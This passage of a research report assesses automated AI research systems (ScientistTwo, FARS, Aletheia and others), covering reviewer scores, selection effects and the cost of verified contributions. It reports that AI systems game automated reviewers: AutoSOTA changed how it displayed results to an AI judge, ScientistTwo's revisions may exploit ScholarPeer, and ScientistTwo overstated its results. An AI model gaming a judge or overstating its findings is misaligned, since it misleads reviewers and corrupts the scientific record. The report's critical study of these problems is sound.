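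### ScientistTwo and its two reviewers

*ScientistTwo*, a September 2026 paper by Google researchers and a colleague, describes a system of the same name that revises its papers in this way. For each task, the system starts from a published machine learning paper and its code. It lists the method's limitations, then proposes and tests ways to overcome them. It also removes parts of the new method one at a time to see which matter. Then it writes a paper.

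An automated reviewer, ScholarPeer, scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, the system plans and runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms, then revises the paper, repeating this process at most twice in total. Another agent can then send the underlying idea back for more work. On a subset of 33 tasks, a paper took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average.

The developers report that the system improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2 percent but the median was 7.7 percent, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

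Two automated reviewers scored the 86 papers, and only one was independent of the revision process. ScholarPeer was part of it, and two of the system's authors had helped to build ScholarPeer. The developers did not use the other one, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, until the final evaluation. They report both reviewers' scores for 49 papers at each stage of revision:

| Stage | ScholarPeer: average score | ScholarPeer: accepted | Stanford reviewer: average score | Stanford reviewer: accepted |
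|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before simulated review | 5.2 | 47% | 5.6 | 49% |
| After one round | 6.9 | 80% | 5.8 | 73% |
| After two rounds | 7.6 | 94% | 5.7 | 69% |

ScholarPeer's average score rose by 2.4 points and the Stanford reviewer's by 0.1. The Stanford reviewer uses a narrower range of scores, so dividing each rise by the standard deviation of that reviewer's first-draft scores gives a fairer comparison. ScholarPeer's rise is then about 1.1 standard deviations and the Stanford reviewer's about 0.2, so ScholarPeer's is still about five times as large.

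The Stanford reviewer accepted 24 of the 49 papers before the first round of revision and 36 afterward, so that round probably improved the papers somewhat. In the second round, ScholarPeer's average rose by another 0.7 points, but the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer papers. The drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the papers improved further.

The gap could have causes other than loopholes. The system may have answered criticisms that only ScholarPeer would make. It also stops revising once a score reaches 8, so it will sometimes stop on a score that is high by chance. The developers could have removed this effect by asking ScholarPeer for a fresh review of each final paper, but a loophole would have raised the fresh score too.

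### The case that the papers are good

The Stanford reviewer gave the drafts 5.6 before any simulated review and gave papers from Google's earlier system, ScientistOne, 4.1, so the revision process can't explain that lead. High ScholarPeer scores also don't simply reflect polished writing. In tests reported in *ScientistOne*, ScholarPeer gave papers by The AI Scientist 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but 1.5 for soundness, and 2.5 out of 10 overall.

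ScientistTwo discarded a result that would have looked good in a paper. On one task, its new method beat the published one on five of six measures, but the agent that checks each part's contribution found that the gain came mostly from general training techniques, not the new idea. A rival system, AutoSOTA, reported a gain from similar techniques on the same task. On another task, AutoSOTA raised its score by changing how it displayed a model's activity to an AI judge, without changing the model.

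The revisions also contained real experiments. ScholarPeer asked whether a new method for predicting values in tables would work with a second model, and the system produced useful evidence by testing it on 50 datasets. The method did better on 9, worse on 5 and about the same on 36. The system reported these counts in full but overstated them, concluding that the gains were "real and backbone-transferable", meaning that they carried over to the other model. If the method made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would still occur about 42 percent of the time.

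### The case that the scores are inflated

The claim that ScientistTwo's papers outscore the average accepted paper depends on small differences. The table compares them with the accepted papers that supplied the problems:

| Source of the problems | Papers (human / ScientistTwo) | ScholarPeer average (human / ScientistTwo) | Stanford reviewer average (human / ScientistTwo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 5 / 4 | 6.8 / 7.0 | 5.2 / 5.4 |
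| NeurIPS 2025 | 38 / 33 | 6.2 / 7.3 | 5.5 / 5.6 |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 64 / 49 | 6.9 / 7.6 | 6.1 / 5.7 |

The ICLR comparison uses only five human papers, from a conference that accepted more than 5,000. For NeurIPS, the difference of 0.1 in the Stanford reviewer's scores is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17. ScientistTwo's averages leave out the 21 problems it failed on.

The two reviewers disagree about how ScientistTwo's papers compare with human-written spotlights, the papers a conference singles out as especially good. ScholarPeer scored ScientistTwo's papers 0.7 points higher than the spotlights, while the Stanford reviewer scored them 0.4 points lower. The second difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The developers accept that the system doesn't yet reach spotlight quality.

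The Stanford reviewer is a weak judge too. Tang and colleagues found that it gave FARS papers an average of 5.00, while human experts gave them 3.23. It may also share some of ScholarPeer's weaknesses, since the reworded abstracts often worked on models they were not tuned to. A rise in its scores is still better evidence of real quality than a rise in ScholarPeer's, but it could also come from exploiting loopholes.

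### Audits and human reviewers

The developers also had AI agents audit the papers from ICML problems in four ways: rerunning the code, looking for broken rules, checking references, and comparing the method with the code. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes the audit protocol, which came from the same group at Google. Meng and Pfister also co-wrote *ScientistTwo*.

The final papers passed every audit, but the system had already run similar checks while it was working, then corrected the papers or threw out the result. Without these repairs, 11 of 50 papers described a method that did not match the code, 19 of 1,840 references were false, and one project broke the rules. The repairs made the papers more accurate, but an auditor that misses a fault during the repairs may miss it again at the end.

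The rerun scores are better evidence, because all 50 projects passed that audit without a separate repair step. But in one audit printed in the paper, the agent reran only the new method, not the baseline it was supposed to beat. A separate check of the same project found the comparison fair.

Nine human experts reviewed 33 of the papers, all from the NeurIPS problems, and compared them with accepted human papers on a scale where 3 means equal. Their scores averaged 3.0 overall, 2.9 for the soundness of the method and 3.5 for the choice of baselines and benchmarks. The paper calls the reviewers experienced but doesn't report who chose them or whether they knew which papers an AI system had written.

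On the NeurIPS problems, the Stanford reviewer put ScientistTwo 0.1 points ahead and ScholarPeer put it 1.1 points ahead, while the experts saw no overall difference. Much of the 1.1-point lead therefore probably reflects ScholarPeer's own preferences. Parity with accepted NeurIPS papers would still be a big advance on the 2025 workshop paper, if blind reviewers confirmed it.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

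Six tests could help to show whether higher scores come from better research or from loopholes:

| Test | Expected if the research is better | Expected if the system found loopholes | Run on ScientistTwo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never used in development | Their scores rise too | Mainly the practice reviewer's scores rise | Yes, with one AI reviewer |
| Neutral rewrite with the same content | Scores hardly change | Scores fall | No |
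| Damaged content with the same presentation | Scores fall | Scores hardly change | No |
| Artifact audit | Claims match the code and results | High-scoring papers still contain mismatches | Yes, by the developers |
| Human papers matched on score | Experts rate both groups equally | Experts prefer the human papers | Only a looser comparison |
| Later replication | Other researchers find similar gains | The gains shrink or disappear | No |

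The neutral rewrite would take little work to run. Kaneko found that paraphrasing a submission partly undid the effect of wording tuned to a reviewer. A tester could have an unrelated model paraphrase both ScientistTwo's papers and the human ones, then score them all again. The human papers serve as a control because paraphrasing might lower any paper's score. If the scores of ScientistTwo's papers fell more than those of the human papers, some of their advantage must have come from wording.

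The damaged-content test would insert a serious flaw into a paper and leave the writing as polished as before. *BadScientist* comes close, but it had no sound version of each paper for comparison. Hamroun's study compared AI reviewers' responses to flaws planted in journal articles, but no system had revised those articles against a reviewer. The most useful version of the test would put the same flaw into ScientistTwo's first and final drafts. If ScholarPeer lowered its score for the first draft but not the final one, revision would have made the flaw harder to detect.

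Matching AI and human papers on score would show whether a given score means the same thing for both. *MLReplicate* reports that human reviewers were much more critical of 10 AI-written papers than the automated reviewers that had accepted them. But they might have been just as critical of human papers with the same automated scores. ScientistTwo's nine experts did compare AI and human papers, but the papers were not matched on score.

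A proper test would have experts rate AI and human papers with equal ScholarPeer scores, without telling them which are which. If experts' ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a half-point difference 80 percent of the time would take about 63 papers of each kind, with one review each. At three hours per review, that is about 380 hours of expert time.

Replication would be the strongest test, because exploiting a reviewer's weaknesses doesn't help a method perform on new data. For example, one of ScientistTwo's forecasting methods reduced average error across seven standard datasets by about 2.5 percent, from 0.1940 to 0.1892. Other researchers could run it on data collected since then and tune the older method just as carefully. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most of the evidence on ScientistTwo comes from its developers, and reports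 searching for a public release of the system without finding one. Outsiders can replicate a result without the system, but they need the papers and code for all 86 reported successes so that the developers don't choose which ones to test.

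## Scoring a system that produces many papers

Even if reviewers are honest and no paper exploits a loophole, a developer can make a system look better than it is by having it write many papers and showing only the best. People can do this too, but someone who writes three papers a year has few to choose from.

### What one accepted paper shows

Suppose every paper a system writes deserves rejection, but reviewers accept 17 percent of such papers by mistake, the rate that Yamada and colleagues give for human reviewers. If each paper's outcome is independent of the others, the chance that reviewers accept at least one of ten submissions is

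1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84 percent. With 17 submissions the chance is above 95 percent. The developer could then truthfully announce that a paper had passed peer review, although the system had never written one that deserved to.

The real chance could be lower. The 17 percent comes from papers by people, many of them close to the threshold, and reviewers probably accept clearly bad papers less often. If the rate were 5 percent, ten submissions would give a 40 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and the developer would need about 45 to reach 90 percent. Papers from one system may also share a fault, and reviewers who notice it could reject the whole batch. But 45 papers at $9 each cost only about $400, so a lower error rate does little to prevent lucky acceptances.

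A more realistic system would write a few good papers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are good, a base rate of 5 percent. The table applies the error rates that Yamada and colleagues report for their automated reviewer and for human reviewers:

| | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted, out of 50 | About 42 (83%) | 24 (48%) |
| Bad papers accepted, out of 950 | 494 (52%) | About 162 (17%) |
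| Share of accepted papers that are good | 8% | 13% |

Either way, most of the accepted papers are bad. The calculation assumes that error rates measured on human conference papers also hold for this batch, and the 5 percent is only an illustration.

In a pool of 1,000 papers with a base rate of 5 percent, 50 are good. If human reviewers accepted 24 of those, they could accept only 24 of the 950 bad papers, a false positive rate of 2.5 percent, for half of the accepted papers to be good. Requiring a second committee to accept each paper as well would help. If the two committees' errors were independent, about 30 percent of the papers that both accepted would be good, but both would accept only 11 or 12 of the 50 good papers.

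### The best of a hundred papers

Suppose a developer has a committee score 100 papers and presents the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the top score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The paper is probably better than most, but it probably also had lucky reviews.

We can estimate how much of the winning paper's score was luck from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, where two committees' average scores for the same papers correlated at 0.58. The winner scored 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a second committee would on average score it 0.58 × 2.5 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a paper's quality is the average score it would get from many such committees, then 1.5 is also the winner's expected quality on the same scale. Its original score overestimates that quality by about one standard deviation. This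 is a selection effect, which arises when someone picks the best of many items and then judges it by the same noisy scores.

The effect grows with the number of papers. All figures in the table are averages, in standard deviations of the committee's scores:

| Papers scored | Top score | Expected quality of that paper | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
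| 100 | 2.51 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

The calculation assumes that paper quality and reviewers' errors are normally distributed and unrelated, and that committees would agree as much about AI-written papers as they did about NeurIPS submissions. An automated reviewer may be less accurate than a committee. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores correlate at about 0.42 with those of a single human reviewer. If a developer used it to pick the best of 100 papers, a human reviewer would on average score the chosen paper only about 1.05 standard deviations above the mean.

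A developer can reasonably use scores to choose a paper, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as a measure of the paper's quality, because that score may partly reflect luck. The developer can remove the luck of the first round by sending the chosen paper to new reviewers and reporting only their scores.

Selection can also happen before a paper exists. Luo and colleagues found that automated research systems choose which experiments to report based partly on the experiments' test results. If a system keeps the best of five experiments for each paper and its developer then keeps the best of 100 papers, the final result has benefited from luck at both steps.

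### A system that released all its papers

Analemma, which built FARS, avoided selecting among finished papers by releasing all of them. Tang and colleagues streamed the run live, and the system saved its plans, code, logs and drafts to a public repository as it worked, which made it hard to drop failures quietly. FARS did screen its research proposals before running any experiments. It started from nine topics in machine learning, but 94 of the 166 papers were on other subjects.

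Tang and colleagues recruited 88 reviewers from 583 volunteers. Most were doctoral students, and 55 of them wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers could see the code and logs. Their instructions were not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a well-designed experiment with a negative result as a real contribution.

Reviewers rated the papers from 0 to 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold, as at ICLR 2026. The average rating was 3.23, and no reviewer gave a paper more than 6. On a scale from 1 to 4, presentation averaged 2.46 and contribution 2.00. Reviewers raised integrity problems in 39 papers (28 percent), including in 43.5 percent of the reviews that gave a 0 and 2 percent of those that gave a 6.

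Sixteen papers had an average rating of 6, so someone promoting the system could truthfully say that 11 percent of the reviewed papers met a leading conference's acceptance threshold. But 14 of the 16 had only one reviewer, and only 2 of the 95 papers with two or more reviews averaged 6.

Even the two papers that averaged 6 may have been lucky, so the ratings give little evidence that they are better than the rest. Because no reviewer gave more than a 6, a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. The 95 papers had 237 reviews, 36 of which gave a 6. If those sixes had been assigned to reviews at random, an average of about 1.3 papers would have received only sixes.

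On the other hand, requiring a 6 from every reviewer is harsh. The three papers that Tang and colleagues present as examples, and later posted as preprints, each received two 6s and a 4. All three would fail this rule, but an area chair at a real conference might have accepted some of them. One reviewer raised integrity concerns about one of the papers, although all of them passed a brief human check before posting.

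FARS cost about $1,120 per paper, so the production cost of a paper that clears the bar is

all 140 reviewed papers: $1,120 × 140 / 16 = $9,800

papers with two or more reviews: $1,120 × 95 / 2 ≈ $53,000

The second figure is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on one person's opinion, but it is very imprecise. With only 2 successes in 95, the true share could plausibly be from 0.3 to 7 percent, so the cost could be as low as $15,000 or higher than $400,000.

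Neither figure includes the reviewers' time, which Tang and colleagues don't report. If each review took 3 hours at the same illustrative $60 an hour, the 237 reviews would add about $21,000 for each of the two papers, for a total of about $75,000. Reading the code and logs probably took longer than that.

The reviewers were also not an independent committee, since they chose which papers to review and two of those named are developers of the system. Reviewers gave a 6 to 31 percent of the papers that had only one review, compared with 15 percent of the reviews of other papers. Some reviewers may have picked papers they expected to like.

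### From 700 problems to four new results

A rating of 6 is still only an opinion, but in mathematics, experts can check whether candidates are correct and new. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* for Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. In December 2025 they ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database.

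Aletheia checks its own answers and returns only those that might be correct. Mathematicians then went through what was left:

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct and on the question Erdős meant to ask | 13 | 1.9% |
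| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and that version was often trivial. Some problems were missing a condition because of a copying error or a slip by Erdős. More often, Aletheia used the wrong meaning of a technical term.

Aletheia had found 5 of the 13 meaningful answers in existing publications. It seemed to have worked out 4 others itself, but people later found earlier solutions. One problem had been settled by a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know that Erdős had posed it. Of the remaining 4 answers, 2 solved a whole problem and 2 solved part of one.

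Feng and colleagues write that the slowest steps were searching the literature and checking that each answer addressed the intended problem. Their count of new results fell from 9 to 5 before they released the study. A later paper from the project, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), lowers the count to 4 because another solution had turned up in the literature, and it could fall again. According to the same paper, none of the four would be enough for a research paper by itself, though mathematicians and AI systems later extended one into a paper.

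The developers could have announced 63 correct answers, 13 solved problems or 9 new results, depending on what they counted. Feng and colleagues published the full breakdown on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that claims about AI speeding up mathematics usually mention the successes and leave out the time people spent on wrong answers and literature searches.

These numbers come from a 2025 model and a list with many neglected problems. AI systems have since solved much harder ones, including the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem that OpenAI's AI disproved in May 2026. A newer benchmark therefore concentrates on important problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes its set of 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person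 had found it.

Each AI system gets one attempt and at most $300 to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none. If GPT-6 Astra spent the full $300 on every conjecture, each solution cost 68 × $300 / 2 = $10,200. That is close to the lower figure for FARS, but the results are much better established, because the proofs had to pass a strict check and Bloom had already judged the conjectures important, whereas a FARS paper could meet the threshold with one favorable review.

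The $10,200 leaves out the time Bloom spent choosing the conjectures and reviewing the 18 statements that weren't yet available in Lean. The score may also understate the systems' ability, because a system can find a correct argument but run out of money before writing the proof in Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results that Lean's library lacks.

### Theories written to fit the results

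Releasing every paper still doesn't reveal selection that happened before the system wrote any of them. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) give an extreme example in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*. They generated 31,460 measures from company accounts that might predict which stocks will do well, such as the ratio of current assets to a measure of profit. Removing duplicates and measures with too little data left 17,074.

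They then compared the returns of stocks that ranked high and low on each measure. The difference was statistically significant for 7,102 measures. If none had predicted anything, about 5 percent, or 854, would have been significant by chance. Stricter tests and corrections for known sources of risk left 183. Novy-Marx and Velikov compared these with more than 200 published predictors and kept 96.

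They used language models only after this, to give each measure an impressive name and to write three papers about it, each with a different economic theory of why the measure predicts returns. The ratio of current assets to profit, for example, became "Operating Liquidity Margin". The 288 papers list their author as I. M. Harking, a reference to HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known.

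Novy-Marx and Velikov used 95 measures for the journal version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026). Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* reports that a newer model wrote four papers on each measure, 380 in total, in about 12 hours. If only one of the four theories about a measure can be right, at least 285 of the papers give a wrong theory, though some of the theories may be compatible. A reviewer who sees only one paper has no way to know that three others explain the same result differently.

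An artifact audit wouldn't solve this problem, because the numbers came from real data and standard tests and could all match the files. Each paper is misleading about the order of events because it presents its theory as if the theory had led to the test.

The statistical results may still have some value, since the measures passed many tests. But those tests used the same historical data, and measures that did well partly by luck will do worse in future. Novy-Marx and Velikov cite a study showing that measures keep only about half of their predictive power in new data, whether they came from data mining or peer-reviewed research. Human researchers evidently have the same problem on a smaller scale.

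Novy-Marx and Velikov think a theory can have value even if it came after the data. They suggest judging it partly by whether it makes correct new predictions beyond the result it was written to explain. According to legend, Newton saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity, but his theory also explained the tides and the motion of the planets. This test would work for AI-written theories too, because a model can easily write four explanations of a known result but can't make all four predict the next one correctly.

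### Choosing a measure

There are several ways to turn a large set of papers into a score. The table gives the FARS result for each:

| Measure | Result for FARS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best paper | An average rating of 6 | Rises with the number of attempts |
| Mean of a random sample | 3.23, though reviewers chose the papers | Hides a few excellent papers among many poor ones |
| Yield | At most about 2%, if a 6 from two or more reviewers counts as proof | Needs a large sample and careful checks |
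| Cost per verified contribution | About $75,000 on the same assumption | Depends on the price of expert time |
| Ability to pick its own best work | Not tested | Needs an outside check of the papers it passes over |

The best paper is a fair measure of what a system can do at all, provided the check almost never makes mistakes. The ten lucky submissions got through because reviewers accept 17 percent of bad papers. A proof checker's error rate, by contrast, is close to zero, so one verified proof of an open conjecture is a real result however many other attempts failed, though those attempts add to its cost.

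Developers can also take the best result across several systems. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, 7 of 10 problems received at least one passing grade. But as Adamczewski and Bloom explain, four systems took part, so the figure doesn't measure how well any one of them did. Grading the 39 submissions took a pool of 30 experts, and organizers would have to repeat that work for each new system.

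The mean score of a random sample estimates the quality of a system's typical paper. It requires far fewer reviews than finding every good paper, and the developer can't improve it by hiding failures. But people sometimes care more about a system's best papers than its typical ones. A system whose papers all deserve a 4 has a higher mean than one where 5 percent deserve a 10 and the rest a 3. Most scientists would probably prefer the second system, if they could find its good papers.

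The second system would score higher on yield, the share of all candidate papers that prove to be real contributions after careful checking. Yield is hard to measure when successes are rare. Experts would need to check about 750 randomly chosen papers to estimate a yield of 2 percent to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence. Small samples can still rule out high yields. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of their 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue, so the share of those agents' papers that would reach it is probably below about 2.5 percent.

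Yield leads directly to the cost of a contribution:

cost per verified contribution = (cost of producing a paper + cost of checking it) / yield

Suppose a paper costs $9 to produce and $720 to check, and 2 percent of papers are real contributions. Each contribution costs $729 / 0.02 = $36,450, of which $450 is for production. Eliminating the production cost would save about 1 percent, while doubling the share of papers that are real contributions would halve the cost of each contribution. The developer of a cheap system therefore has much more to gain from improving its papers than from making them cheaper.

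This is the best single measure for someone deciding whether to use a system, because it includes the work the system creates for other people. Its weakness is that "verified" can mean anything from two favorable reviews to an independent replication. Two costs are comparable only if the checks were equally strict and the contributions were about equally important.

A system that can pick out its own best work could be useful even with a low yield. Suppose it writes 100 papers, two of them good, and ranks both in its top ten. Experts would have to check only ten papers, and the cost per contribution would fall from $36,450 to $4,050. If the ranking were no better than chance, the top ten would usually contain neither good paper.

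People aren't especially good at ranking their own papers either. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Coauthors disagreed about as often when ranking their joint papers. Authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance by a factor of about three. Since NeurIPS decisions are noisy, some authors who disagreed with them may have been right about which paper was better.

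The evidence on Aletheia is mixed. On the Erdős problems, only 63 of the 200 gradable answers that passed its own check were correct, and we don't know whether it discarded any correct ones. It did much better in the first round of First Proof in February 2026. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports that it gave no answer to four of the ten problems, and that most of the experts consulted judged its answers to the other six correct. But these are the better results from two runs with newer models, so each run alone may have been less reliable.

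A direct test would have the system rank all its papers before anyone reviewed them. Experts who had not seen the ranking would then check the top ten and a random sample of the others. If the top ten were no better than the sample, the ranking would be useless. The sample would also show whether the system was discarding good work.

### What developers should disclose

Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Developers who want a success taken seriously should report the denominator, starting with how many ideas, experiments and papers the system produced, including those it abandoned. If people or programs searched a dataset first, the count should start with that search. For the finance project, that means counting the 31,460 measures behind its 380 papers.

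For each selection step, developers should report who or what made the choice, the criteria, and how many candidates remained. The AI Scientist's workshop result would be much harder to interpret if its developers had not disclosed that people chose the three submissions from 37 write-ups. Developers should also report any advice that people gave the system along the way, because it may have improved the papers as well as the choice among them.

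The record should include every submission to every venue, with the scores and any withdrawals or resubmissions. Sending one weak paper to ten conferences gives the system ten chances of a lucky acceptance, as does sending ten weak papers to one conference. Developers should also state how many hours people spent checking the papers, what expertise they had, and how much the rejected candidates cost.

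Outsiders can't easily verify these counts afterward, because a developer can delete failed runs. It is better for the developer to announce the number of papers and the selection rules in advance, or to publish the work as it happens, as Analemma did. The number of attempts and the hours of checking reveal little about how a system works, so companies can report both even though they may want to protect their methods. They can also release every paper without filling the literature with poor ones. Analemma put all 166 on its own site and posted only three as preprints, labeled as AI-generated.

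## Whether assessment can keep up with production

Even if developers release every paper and disclose every failure, someone has to check the papers. Optimists expect checking to take less effort over time, because AI systems can check papers as well as write them, and researchers can record their work in forms that are easier to check. Pessimists reply that easy production also removes the clues that editors and reviewers once used to decide which papers deserved their time.

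Checking would have to keep getting more efficient for assessment to keep up with production. Suppose the 12 hours that reviewers spend on a conference paper consist of 8 hours on validity and honest reporting, 2 on novelty and 2 on importance. If AI took over all the work on validity and honest reporting, the same reviewers could handle three times as many papers. But the number of papers under review at ICLR roughly doubled between 2026 and 2027, and at that rate submissions would outgrow the threefold gain in about a year and a half.

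### Checking with AI

Ma points out that a research community can filter its literature only while its members have enough time to check all the papers. Ma gives two reasons why better AI may not be enough. First, paper mills and authors who need publications can keep using unreliable systems as long as plausible papers earn rewards. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, which even a better checker still has to go through one by one.

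The second reason applies mainly to work that still needs an expert. It is weaker for checks a machine can do alone, since AAAI's system reviewed nearly 23,000 papers in a day.

Brodeur and colleagues (2026) compared 103 teams that tried to reproduce published research, to test how much of that work AI could take over. Teams without AI succeeded 94 percent of the time, teams with AI assistance 91 percent, and teams in which AI led the work about 37 percent. If the three groups were about the same size, the first two differ by only one team. Assistance may still have saved time, which a success rate doesn't measure. But a venue that wants to check thousands of papers needs AI to lead the work, and AI-led teams failed most often.

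The models in that study are well out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated it with late-2026 models. Zong and Zhang write that automated checkers still miss many serious errors, but two of the three studies they cite are from 2025. AI is already a useful checker in some fields. GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed errors in physicists' own solutions, and proof checkers can verify mathematical proofs without a human reader.

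Researchers who use AI already spend some of the time it saves on checking its output. In a survey cited by Achim, 46 percent of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time on checking. But people usually know what they asked an AI system to do, which makes its output easier to check than a stranger's paper.

Zong and Zhang argue that people will have to stay involved even if AI becomes an excellent checker, because someone has to take responsibility for what enters the scientific record. Taking responsibility doesn't require people to repeat every check. They would need to be able to understand and challenge the evidence, which could take much less time.

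### Papers built for checking

Checking also gets easier if the author keeps a record of where each claim came from. Google's *ScientistOne* describes an automated research system that does this as it works. The system reads up to 100 papers in full and keeps a database record of those it may cite. After running its experiments, it drafts an outline and tags every factual claim in it with its source, such as a line in the experiment log.

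A program then checks that each source exists and that the reported score matches the chosen run. An AI critic looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons. The system writes the paper from the corrected outline and compares the finished text with the sources again, because rewording a sentence can change its meaning. It rewrites or deletes claims that fail.

The developers compared ScientistOne with four other systems on five problems in computer systems, such as reducing the cost of moving data between cloud servers. All five used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and wrote 15 papers each:

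| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers whose code broke the task's rules | False references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
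| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because scores on one of the problems depend on hardware speed. The AI Scientist's results for rules and code are hard to interpret, since its developers built it for training neural networks and the Google team had to rewrite many of its instructions.

On each of the four checks, at least one rival matched or came close to ScientistOne, but no rival did well on all of them. DeepScientist, for example, reproduced 11 of its 12 scores, but a fifth of its references were false.

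The tags also let a program check ScientistOne's numbers quickly. It matched 627 of 639 numerical claims to the right line of the log, with a 5 percent tolerance. Most of the 12 failures were the program's own mistakes, such as treating a graphics card's memory size as an experimental result.

This is good evidence that a system can be built to write papers that are easier to check, but the same team designed both the system and the audit. Some false claims also got through. One paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" that used a language model to guide its search, but the code followed a fixed routing procedure and never called one. The verifier also had trouble with vague claims such as "near-optimal", which can't be disproved by a single number.

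A traceable paper isn't necessarily a good one. ScholarPeer, the automated reviewer, accepted 6 of ScientistOne's 15 papers and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 10. That was higher than any rival's average, but the reviews still listed missing comparisons and narrow tests as weaknesses. The audit didn't cover novelty or importance.

Ma wants authors to publish a similar record for human work, a network of claims and evidence that Ma calls a blueprint. In a blueprint, the claim that method A beats method B might depend on the results of several runs and on the assumption that the authors tuned both methods equally well. A reviewer who doubts the claim can attach an objection for the authors to answer. A program can also warn the authors when a claim marked as supported has no linked evidence.

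The author makes the blueprint once, and every reader benefits. If a blueprint takes four hours to make and saves each reader one hour, it breaks even with four readers, about as many as review a conference paper. Whether blueprints save that much time is still untested. Ma also accepts that an AI system could invent a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper, although contradictions might be easier to spot in the diagram.

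### The signals that cheap production removes

Reviewers can't read everything closely, so editors look for signs of which papers deserve attention. AI may be making some of these signs misleading. Achim cites a study in which more sophisticated writing was associated with greater publication success for human-written manuscripts, but with less success for AI-assisted ones. Another study he cites found that AI made tailored job applications less informative, so employers became worse at identifying stronger workers.

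Achim's model shows how the loss of such a signal could reduce how much knowledge peer review establishes. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, or how ambitious it is, and uses this to decide how deeply reviewers should check it. Reviewers are volunteers who give more time when they expect each hour to establish more knowledge.

Scope is a useful signal as long as weaker researchers find ambitious work too costly to imitate. They will stick to modest papers if

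benefit of the review given to ambitious papers − benefit of the review given to modest papers ≤ extra cost of an ambitious paper

Suppose the left side is 10 for a weaker researcher, and an ambitious paper costs 12 more to produce than a modest one. This researcher will submit a modest paper, so the editor can tell weaker researchers from stronger ones. If AI cuts the extra cost to 3, the weaker researcher will submit an ambitious paper too, and the editor can no longer use scope to tell the two groups apart.

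The editor could demand even more ambitious papers in return for the same review, but reviewers would then have more to check. Achim proves that preserving the original difference in benefits would eventually take more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The editor could instead make imitation less tempting by giving ambitious papers less scrutiny and modest ones more. But this moves reviewers' time away from the strongest work, where checking would establish the most knowledge.

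Past some level of technology, as research becomes easier to produce, even the best possible editor can't get more verified knowledge from the same amount of reviewer time and may get less. If reviewers see that their time achieves less, they volunteer less of it. In one version of the model, if 10 percent more reviewer time would add about 5 percent more verified knowledge, this withdrawal increases a 3 percent loss to about 4 percent. The decline can level off once the editor treats all researchers alike, but under some assumptions it continues indefinitely.

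Achim's model produces this result with a fixed number of researchers, so it doesn't require a large increase in papers. If the editor can observe quality directly, making papers easier to produce never reduces verified knowledge or reviewer time, and may increase both. The harm in the model therefore comes entirely from the editor's inability to tell good work from bad.

Any reliable signal of quality that an editor can get before a full review should therefore help, and Achim shows that it becomes more valuable as production gets cheaper. For an automated research system, the signal could be its record on checkable tasks or in audits of a random sample of its papers. But Achim assumes that nobody can manipulate the signal, and a developer could easily do so by choosing which papers to audit.

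The model also assumes that checking a given paper takes as much reviewer time as before, which optimists dispute. Achim shows that better checking technology would increase verified knowledge, but the theory doesn't establish whether that technology will improve fast enough, where the threshold lies, or whether science has reached it. Society could benefit overall even if verified knowledge falls, because research would also take fewer resources to produce.

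### How authors and reviewers affect each other

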